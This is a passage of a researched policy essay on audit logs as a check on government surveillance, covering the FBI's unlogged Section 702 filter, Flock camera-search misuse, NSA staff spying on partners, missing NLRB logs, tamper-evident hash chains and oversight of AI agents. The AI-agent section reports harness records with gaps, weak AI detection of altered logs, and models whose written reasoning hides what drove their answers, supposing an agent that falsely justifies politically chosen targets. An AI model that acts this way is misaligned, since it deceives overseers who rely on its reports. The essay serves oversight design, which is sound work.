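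The number of searches for Americans then fell sharply, from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's press release, *ODNI Releases 13th Annual Intelligence Community Transparency Report*, calls the 34 percent rise in 2025 a slight increase. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* points out that the FBI has also changed how it counts, so the published figures now approximate the number of Americans searched for rather than the number of searches. This makes them look better beside the millions of searches reported for 2021, but it cannot explain the fall between 2023 and 2025, because the figures for both years use the new method.

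Compliance also improved. In the year after the 2024 reforms, the National Security Division checked about 9,089 searches, counting repeats, that the FBI had labelled as searches for Americans. It found that 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. Of these, 68 failed the legal test. In 37 of them the user made a typing error, in 13 the user had not narrowed the search as planned, and in 18, or 0.2 percent of all the searches checked, the user did not have enough facts to justify the search. Most of the rest met the legal test but did not have a lawyer's approval.

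The inspector general relied on the division's judgement and did not recheck individual searches. The full audit also covers only searches that FBI staff label correctly. When the division examined 10,667 searches that several offices had labelled as searches for foreigners, it found 64 that were really for Americans. Staff had run most of these without the required approval. The share is small, and one user working from outdated guidance applied many of the wrong labels, but the mislabelled searches show how a person can avoid the strictest checks by choosing the wrong option in a menu.

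The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) concludes that the reforms appear to be working. The board's staff wrote the report, and the board had too few members to vote on it. The report attributes much of the improvement to having at least three people now review each search for an American. It also warns, as many FBI and Justice Department witnesses did, that staff may be avoiding searches they ought to run. Witnesses described "audit fatigue" and said colleagues called the penalties for mistakes "FISA jail." But nobody has studied why the number of searches fell, and none of the staff the inspector general interviewed admitted to being reluctant themselves.

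Searches for politicians, journalists, religious leaders and similar people rose instead, from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told the board that it had not formally studied why but thought operational need and greater familiarity with the rules were likely causes. The increase came as Dan Bongino replaced Abbate as deputy director. Bongino declined an interview with the inspector general. Without a record of rejected requests, outsiders cannot tell whether staff asked for more of these searches or the FBI turned down fewer.

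### The filter that left no record

These figures leave out an unknown number of searches. From 2014, the FBI's main Section 702 system had a tool called the participants filter. An agent viewing a foreign target's communications could list the people in contact with that target, see how often each appeared, and select one to read only that person's messages.

Suppose the target is a foreign arms dealer and one of the dealer's 40 contacts is an American journalist. An agent who typed the journalist's name into the search box would need the deputy director's approval, and auditors would check the search. Selecting the journalist in the filter could bring up much the same messages, but the system did not require a reason or approval and did not record the search.

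Justice Department lawyers have no access to the system, but they visit FBI field offices and sometimes watch staff use it. They learned of the filter in August 2024, during one of these reviews. They alerted the court and spent about six months deciding whether using the filter counted as a query. In February 2025 they concluded that it did, and the FBI switched the filter off. The FBI later restored a version that records each use and asks for the same information as an ordinary search. The problem became public only in September 2025, when the government released the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

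The government thinks the filter did little harm. It nearly always displayed messages that the agent's first search had already found, so if that search was lawful, the filter search usually would have been too. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board rates the likely risk to privacy as minimal, and the National Security Division judged that "most, but not necessarily all" of the filter searches probably met the legal test. The division found no sign that anyone had used the filter to look for politicians or journalists, but the system had kept no record of past uses, so there was very little evidence to check.

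Critics object to the missing record. Just Security argues that nobody knows how many searches for Americans the FBI ran in 2024 and 2025, or how many complied with the law. The advocacy group Demand Progress says the public will probably never fully understand what happened.

How much the missing searches would lower the compliance rate depends on how many there were. Suppose, as a made-up example, that agents used the filter to look at Americans 2,000 times in the year when auditors checked 9,089 searches. The Justice Department accepts that such uses probably broke the rules on approval, written reasons and record-keeping. If all 2,000 did, the number of violations would rise from 127 to 2,127 and the compliance rate would fall from 98.6 to about 81 percent. With only 100 such uses, the compliance rate would be 97.5 percent. The rate of searches with no legal justification might hardly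 change in either case, since most filter searches may have been justified.

The government is probably right that the filter revealed few messages an agent could not already have read. But picking out every one of an American's emails is more intrusive than scrolling past them among thousands of others, which is why the law regulates searches for Americans. The filter also let agents search without approval from a lawyer or deputy director, who could have refused. The people who configured the system probably did not intend this, since they built the filter before the rules on approval and written reasons existed, and nobody recognised it as a search for another ten years.

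### The March 2026 ruling and the lapse of the law

The court renewed its approval of the programme for another year on 17 March 2026 but objected to filter tools still in use. Its opinion remains classified. The New York Times, relying on talking points the administration sent to Congress, reported that the court told agencies to re-engineer the tools to follow the rules for searching for Americans (cited in The American Prospect, 2026). According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), which draws on press accounts, the FBI had been using a second filter like the one it switched off, seemingly with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and CIA had similar tools.

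The Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement, concludes that all three agencies' 2025 figures are incomplete and that abuses could be going undetected. The oversight board's public report, which appeared two weeks after the ruling, still described compliance at these agencies as high. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the opinion. The American Prospect reports that the government must publish significant opinions like this one within 180 days, in this case by mid-September, but had not done so by early December. In June the Cato Institute (2026) complained that Senator Ron Wyden's efforts to get the opinion released had been stonewalled, and that the FBI did not plan to start handing over its own records of violations until August, beginning with 128 pages.

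The court's annual approval does not extend the law itself (Nextgov, *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*, 2026). Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after members of both parties helped defeat a temporary extension (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026), but the surveillance continued. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, explains that the agencies may keep collecting while the court's approval lasts, and that companies must still hand over the data. The Brennan Center calculates that the approval runs until 17 March 2027.

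In November the attorney general and the heads of the intelligence community and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. More than 25 civil society groups opposed adding an extension to the annual defence bill without a proper debate. They want agencies to get a warrant or other court order before searching for Americans' private communications. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November.

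A warrant requirement would let a judge, instead of an FBI lawyer, refuse a search. Just Security argues that it would also reduce audit fatigue, because an agent with a weak case would face a judge's refusal instead of disciplinary action. But the requirement would still depend on the software identifying each search, so an agent who used an unrecorded filter would not have asked a judge either.

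### What outsiders found in Flock's logs

The FBI's logs are secret, so the public relies on officials' descriptions of them. Outsiders have found it far easier to see logs from Flock Safety, an American company that sells licence-plate cameras to police. The cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads the plates. A police force can let other forces search its camera data, so an officer in Texas can look for a car in Washington state.

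Each search left an entry in the log of every force whose cameras it covered. The entry gave the officer's name, the time, the plate and a "reason" typed in by the officer. Someone who obtained one small town's log under a public records law could therefore see searches by officers all over the country.

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media used a log from Danville, Illinois, to report more than 4,000 searches of Flock's camera network that local and state police had made on behalf of federal agents or with a possible immigration purpose. Officers had entered reasons such as "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement). ICE had no contract with Flock at the time, so local officers were giving it access to cameras that many of the towns had installed to deal with local crime.

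That same month an officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched some 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman, giving the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said her family had been worried about her safety, and Flock defended the search as an effort to find a missing person. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later obtained police records showing that officers had also opened a death investigation over the fetus and asked prosecutors about charging her. The log drew attention to the search, but people needed the other records to learn its purpose.

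The foundation also examined about 12 million searches from late 2024 to October 2025 and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. A one-word reason such as "protest" does not show whether an officer was tracking people who attended or investigating a crime such as assault or vandalism, and some of these officers may have been doing the latter. Other officers entered only "investigation", which gives outside reviewers no basis for questioning the search. The counts therefore include only searches for which officers recorded a connection to protests.

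Officers have also used Flock to follow people they know. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* reports more than a dozen cases around the United States, and another count is at least 18. One of the officers, Jarmarus Brown of Orange City, Florida, looked up his ex-girlfriend's plate at least 69 times over several months in 2024, her mother's at least 24 times and her father's at least 15. A colleague, Shadrich King, saw the ex-girlfriend's car on Brown's screen and told him to stop because he could get in trouble. Brown said he would stop.

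Brown ran at least 108 searches on three plates belonging to one family, so a simple monthly list of the plates each officer searched for most often would probably have exposed him. The log contained everything needed for such a list, but someone still had to compile it.

### The redaction of the shared logs

In December 2025 Flock removed officers' names and licence plates from the logs that police forces share with each other. It argued that publishing these details could endanger officers and reveal active investigations. Each force keeps a full record of its own officers' searches, so a police chief or prosecutor can still investigate an officer suspected of misuse. Flock also points out that its permanent record of searches has helped to convict officers who misused the system. The company had earlier introduced filters to block searches related to immigration or abortion in states that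 forbid them, but an officer can get past a word filter by typing a vaguer reason.

Part of this defence is reasonable. A suspect could learn from a published log that police are looking for a particular car, and a violent man could learn which town's police are searching for his missing wife. Removing the plate numbers from the log prevents this.

But the redaction also hides information from people outside the force that ran the search. A town can still see that a distant police force searched its cameras, but not that the same officer looked for the same car 69 times. A woman who fears that an officer is following her can no longer find her plate in another town's log. The complete record now stays with the officer's force, which may be embarrassed by what it contains. Flock could have replaced each name and plate with a code that stayed the same in every search. Readers could then have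 spotted repeated searches without seeing names or plates, although the woman still could not have found her own plate.

### The NSA's twelve cases

In September 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance, the agency's inspector general, George Ellard, sent Senator Chuck Grassley a list of twelve confirmed cases since the start of 2003 in which staff had intentionally misused the agency's power to intercept communications. Several of these staff had spied on partners or former partners.

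On his first day with access to the system, one man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. A routine audit found the searches four days later, and he said he had only wanted to practise.

Audits did not catch everyone so quickly. In 2004 an employee told the agency's security staff that she had targeted a foreign number from her husband's phone because she suspected him of being unfaithful. As a result, the agency had recorded his calls. Another employee admitted, during an investigation into something else, that she had targeted her foreign boyfriend's number. She said she routinely entered the numbers of foreigners she met socially to make sure they were not "shady characters".

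From about 1998 to 2003, a man posted abroad listened to the calls of foreign women, targeting nine phone numbers in all. One of the women, who worked for the US government and was in a relationship with him, came to suspect that he was listening. The investigation began after she told another government employee, although his agency had the technical means to record what he was doing throughout those five years.

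Twelve cases in a decade is a small number for such a large agency, but it includes only those that investigators confirmed. Staff who misused the system without confessing or alarming anyone might never have been counted.

### How each kind of abuse came to light

| How it came to light | FBI, Section 702 | Flock | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit or official review | The improper searches of 2016 to 2021; the filter, during a field office review | State officials in Illinois reviewed searches of local cameras | The ex-girlfriend's six email addresses |
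| Confession | Field offices reported four improper searches themselves | No case described here | The husband's phone; the boyfriend's number |
| Colleague | No case described here | King saw Brown's screen and warned him | A government employee heard one woman's suspicion |
| Victim | No case described here | A Milwaukee woman looked up her own plate | The woman who suspected her calls were tapped |
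| Outside reader | None possible, because the logs are secret | The immigration, abortion and protest searches | None possible, because the logs are secret |

Audits worked best when there were many mistakes. Reviewers examining thousands of FBI queries could see that staff in many offices misunderstood the same rule, which no single colleague or victim would have noticed. Unlike the managers who received the Robodebt and Dutch warnings, the reviewers worked outside the agency they were checking and had to report violations to a court that could demand changes.

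The FBI's internal auditors were in a weaker position. Their office had more than a dozen vacancies, which limits what auditors can find even when the logs are complete. In April 2025 the office's head resigned after learning that the FBI would abolish the post and fold the office into another division. The inspector general recommended that the National Security Division keep checking every search for an American even if the legal requirement to do so expired.

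An official review found that a button labelled as a filter performed searches. The system had not logged those searches, so an auditor who read only the logs would have missed them. Lawyers had to visit an office where people were working to recognise what the button did.

Personal misuse more often came to light through people. Victims can notice misuse that looks normal in a log, for example when an ex-boyfriend always seems to know where they have been. The woman in Milwaukee was suspicious and checked her plate on a website built from released Flock logs, which showed that an officer had searched for it repeatedly. People whose emails the FBI searches under Section 702 have no similar way to check, and most will never suspect anything, which may be why none of them appears in the table.

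King could warn Brown only because he happened to be sitting within view of the screen. A private warning also falls short of whistleblowing, because the only person it reaches who can stop the searches is the one making them. If an AI agent ran searches on an officer's instructions, a colleague might have no screen to see, so the log would matter more.

Internal auditors find it hardest to question searches that their own police force approves of. An officer who looked up a car for immigration agents may have had a supervisor's approval and entered an honest reason, so an internal audit would find a properly recorded, permitted search. Reporters and campaigners were able to object to the purpose because someone outside the force held a copy of the log. Since the redaction, they can still count searches by the reason given, but when an officer enters only "investigation", the log now gives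 them no name, plate or purpose.

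## Whether audit logs can replace human witnesses

The log of Jarmarus Brown's licence-plate searches did not by itself alert anyone, but his colleague Shadrich King understood the searches after one look at the screen. As software takes over official work, agencies will have more logs but fewer employees who, like King, can understand the activity they record.

| | Audit log | Human witness |
|---|---|---|
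| What it preserves | The events its designers chose to record, in exact detail | Whatever the person saw or heard, including spoken orders |
| Grasp of purpose | Only the reason someone typed in | Can often work it out from context |
| Raising an alarm | Only if someone has programmed one | Can report without being asked |
| How to silence it | Switch off recording, delete entries or deny access | Threaten, dismiss, transfer or prosecute the person |
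| In court | Somebody must vouch for the system that made it | Testifies under oath and faces cross-examination |

Witnesses misremember, lie and hold grudges, and a log can clear someone they wrongly accuse. American federal courts usually admit a computer log if a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate records. Lawyers can question that person about the system, but that person may not know why an officer searched for a particular woman. Even if the officer typed a reason into the log, the court may want to hear it from the officer.

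### How a tamper-evident log works

A log is useless as evidence if its owner can edit it undetected. Tamper-evident logging makes edits detectable by giving each entry a fingerprint, a number calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an entry therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one.

Suppose a police log has three entries, and a computer turns each one into a number. A toy version of H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the entry's number and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from zero. Someone then changes "protester" to "burglar" in the second entry, which changes that entry's number from 507 to 612.

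| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for a stolen car | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| 2. Search for a protester | 507, edited to 612 | 31 × 214 + 507 = 7,141, so 141 | 31 × 214 + 612 = 7,246, so 246 |
| 3. Search for a missing child | 330 | 31 × 141 + 330 = 4,701, so 701 | 31 × 246 + 330 = 7,956, so 956 |

If the editor doesn't change the stored fingerprints, anyone who recalculates the chain gets 246 for the second entry instead of 141. Anybody could forge this toy version, but real systems use functions designed so that nobody can feasibly find a different entry with the same fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses one such function, SHA-256, and numbers the rows so that a checker can tell a missing row from an altered one.

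An editor who controls the whole log can recalculate every later fingerprint too. The forged log is then consistent and ends in 956, and only someone who already has the number 701 can expose it. Deleting the third entry is even easier, because the first two still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system, therefore recommends keeping the latest fingerprint and the number of entries somewhere else. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that anyone who relies on a log kept by its operator must still trust that operator.

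If an outside body received the log's latest fingerprint every hour, a forger could rewrite at most the last hour of entries without being detected. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the entries, so even a secret agency could send one to a court without disclosing its searches.

*NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked fingerprints to older work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents, and credits Schneier and Kelsey with a way to protect log entries written before an intruder takes over a computer. That protection helps much less against an agency that has controlled the computer from the start.

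Fingerprints protect only what reaches the log. They cannot reveal a search that the system never recorded, as happened with the FBI's filter tool, or an order that a supervisor gave over the telephone. They also cannot show whether a recorded reason is true. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a coding agent's software is made to write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the AI model's reply, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. The chain of fingerprints passed verification in all 28 runs.

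### The missing records at the National Labor Relations Board

Daniel Berulis worked on cloud systems at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that handles complaints about unfair labour practices. In April 2025 he told Congress that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative, had arrived at the agency in early March. His sworn declaration accompanies Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025).

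Berulis said a senior IT official passed on an instruction to keep no logs or records of the accounts created for DOGE. He said those accounts were to have more access than the agency's chief information officer had, enough to hide, redirect or delete logs. On about 5 March, Berulis found a large gap in the records of new network resources and discovered that a monitoring tool was switched off.

Other records still showed activity. Outgoing traffic had jumped without the incoming traffic that a software update would produce, and cloud bills had risen 8 percent in a month although the report listed no new resources. Berulis estimated that about 10 gigabytes had left the agency's case system, which holds union members' personal details, witness testimony and companies' confidential data, according to NPR's *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025).

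The chief information officer took Berulis seriously and convened about ten colleagues. In late March the agency's head of security decided to report the matter to the federal cyber-incident team. But in early April he and Berulis learned of instructions to drop the report. Days later Berulis found a threatening note taped to his door, with drone photographs of him walking in his neighbourhood. It is unclear who left it.

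The agency's spokesman told NPR that DOGE had neither requested nor received access, and that an internal investigation had found no breach. A year later, GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) reported no sign-ins by two DOGE staff between 16 April and 25 July 2025. Agency officials told GAO that DOGE had first contacted them on 15 April, which contradicts Berulis's account. But GAO did not examine March, because the agency's inspector general was already investigating that period.

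GAO also could not verify how much access the two staff had received to two personnel systems, because the agency had deleted their accounts on those systems in August 2025. Wired's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) describes this as deleting the records of what DOGE had viewed. That goes further than GAO, which still had sign-in logs for the staff's main accounts and found no use of those main accounts.

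The inspector general's investigation was still open in July 2026, and there was no public sign of its findings by early December, so Berulis's account of what happened in March remains unproven. He wrote that missing logs and immature tools made it impossible to prove what data had left. Some of the gaps may be innocent, since his colleagues also reported misconfigured or missing monitoring tools. A complete log could have either confirmed his suspicions or cleared DOGE.

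Berulis noticed the gap because he knew what records the system normally kept, and because the billing and network systems kept separate records. An automated check could also have compared those records, but someone would have had to set it up beforehand and keep the new accounts from accessing it.

### Logs of AI agents

An AI agent can leave a much fuller record than a human official, whose thoughts investigators cannot read. The software that runs the agent, called the harness, can store every instruction, every search and much of the reasoning the model writes before it acts.

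But the harness, the software that runs the agent, usually writes the only record. Dai and colleagues examined 16 systems for building agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, produced records with missing material in 19 of 28 runs, even though no one had tampered with them. It rejected some of the model's requests and recorded neither the requests nor the rejections, yet each record looked complete. In a government system, a similar gap could hide an agent's objection to an order.

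The researchers also altered 115 records, each in one place, and asked three AI models and a panel of people whether anyone had tampered with them. One model flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the unaltered ones. Another flagged 85 percent of the altered records but 42 percent of the unaltered ones. The human panel, by majority vote, flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the unaltered ones.

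Comparing two records worked far better than reading one carefully. The test environment kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model. In one set of runs, an automatic comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. These were coding tasks, and the researchers controlled the ledger, whereas a government agency that controlled both records could falsify both.

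*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented firm to explain what a second record can prove. The firm claims that a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. The agent, the server that grants permission and the mail gateway each keep a log. One email disproves the claim, because the server's complete log contains no permission for it, even though the agent's log contains a confirmation click. The gateway also recorded an email missing from the agent's log, and the records don't show whether the agent or a person using the same account sent it.

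It is harder to show that the firm's claim is true, because the firm must rule out violations that left no record. A second record can therefore help an honest agency clear itself and help investigators catch a dishonest one.

People could not read all these logs unaided. If an agency's AI agents took a million actions a day and one person could check 500 a day, the agency would need 2,000 reviewers. Forethought suggests that people use AI to find patterns across many sessions and compare them with each user's official duties. This could flag an official who works on farm subsidies but searched for a journalist forty times in a month, even if each search may look routine on its own.

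AI reviewers would make errors too. If ten of 10,000 records were altered, a reviewer that performed like the first model in the tampering test would catch about five of them and wrongly flag about 500 unaltered records. A reviewer built on the same model as the agents might also share their blind spots, or a secret loyalty that someone had trained into both.

An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence than its actions. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave AI models multiple-choice questions that contained hints. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. Newer models may differ, but an agent that chose people to investigate because of their politics could likewise write that it had chosen them for unpaid tax.

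AI reviewers may also trust such explanations too readily. In tests by Dai and colleagues, models overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their evidence that rested on anything beyond the agent's own words. Reviewers should therefore check an agent's explanation against the data it opened and what it did next.

### Who should be able to read the logs

Forethought wants AI developers to tell several trusted groups who is using their systems and for what. These groups would include legislators from all major parties, because a ruling party may not want to investigate its own leader. A developer that does not give these groups access to a powerful capability should at least give them logs and transcripts of its use. The public would get redacted information about high-stakes uses, such as military ones, and independent auditors would check the redactions.

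Minority parties in Congress have little power to obtain logs without such a rule. In September 2025, Representative John Larson introduced a resolution requesting audit logs and other records of DOGE's access to Social Security data. The resolution had 18 Democratic cosponsors and no Republican ones, according to *Proposed AI and cybersecurity legislation* (2025). It would take effect only if the House adopted it.

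In November 2026 Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House education and workforce committee, asked federal agencies to preserve their records for the next Congress. Law360's *House Democrat Urges Labor Agencies To Preserve Records* lists the National Labor Relations Board among those agencies. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats released a letter warning that officials who wilfully destroy federal records face up to three years in prison. That threat may protect existing logs, but it does not create records of activity that nobody logged.

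A stronger approach would make logging a condition of using the system. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that the executive branch get Congress's approval before it uses advanced AI in areas such as criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and domestic military operations. Congress could attach reporting requirements and make the approval void if an agency breaks them. A new expert office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, would advise members.

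O'Keefe does not specifically call for access to logs, but Congress could make it a condition of approval. O'Keefe accepts that a gridlocked Congress may handle technical decisions badly. Because the law would forbid unapproved uses, gridlock would block dangerous systems, but it would also block useful ones. The ban would be hard to enforce if the executive branch ignored it, because that branch controls federal prosecutors.

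Judges can order an agency to produce logs, but usually only after someone sues. People who do not know that an AI agent has searched their records have no reason to go to court. A standing court, like the one that supervises Section 702 surveillance, can review a programme without waiting for someone to sue. Such a court still relies heavily on the government to report violations, so it would need direct access to the logs, and technical staff to read them.

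Public access lets outsiders find abuses that officials approve of, as happened with the Flock logs before the company removed names and plates. But it can fail when the public most wants answers. NPR (2025) reported that the news site FedScoop had requested records about Berulis's allegations and been refused because releasing them might interfere with an open investigation. More than a year later, that investigation was still open.

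Publishing whole logs would also expose the people whose records an agency had searched. The *aiAuthZ* design can reduce some of this risk by making old personal data unreadable while preserving proof that each decision took place. Agencies could also publish just the number and type of searches and give the full entries only to cleared inspectors, who would need to confirm the published figures.

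### What a log needs to do a witness's work

Suppose an immigration agency uses AI agents to search tax and phone records. Every search could pass through a gateway, run by a court's technical staff, that keeps its own list of searches. Each night a computer would compare that list with the agency's log, revealing any search made through the gateway but missing from the log. The court and a legislative committee would also receive a cryptographic fingerprint of the log every hour, so the agency could not rewrite earlier entries without creating a mismatch.

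An inspector at the court would investigate mismatches and check matching entries for improper searches. The inspector would need authority to suspend the agents' access, because the agency's managers could ignore a report, just as warnings about Robodebt were ignored. Access could also stop automatically if the gateway lost contact with the court, so switching off the log would also stop the searches.

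The inspector would then become the person worth silencing. A fixed term, a protected budget and a right to report to legislators of every party would make that harder. American inspectors general show how vulnerable such a person can be. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz, 2026) describes oversight weakened by mass firings and cancelled reports. The NLRB's inspector general has an office of seven people, including herself. Its *Semiannual Report* (NLRB Office of Inspector General, 2026) records that she requested a budget of $2.3 million and that the agency accepted a proposed $600,000 cut to the office's budget. She warned that her office could not maintain sufficient oversight without the requested money. The office had also recommended in August 2025 that the agency meet federal event-logging requirements, and that recommendation remained open.

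Even this arrangement would miss searches of a copy of the database that the agency kept elsewhere. Investigators might infer the copy from a large download or an unexplained bill, as Berulis inferred hidden activity at the NLRB. Otherwise they would need an employee who knew about the copy and was willing to tell them.
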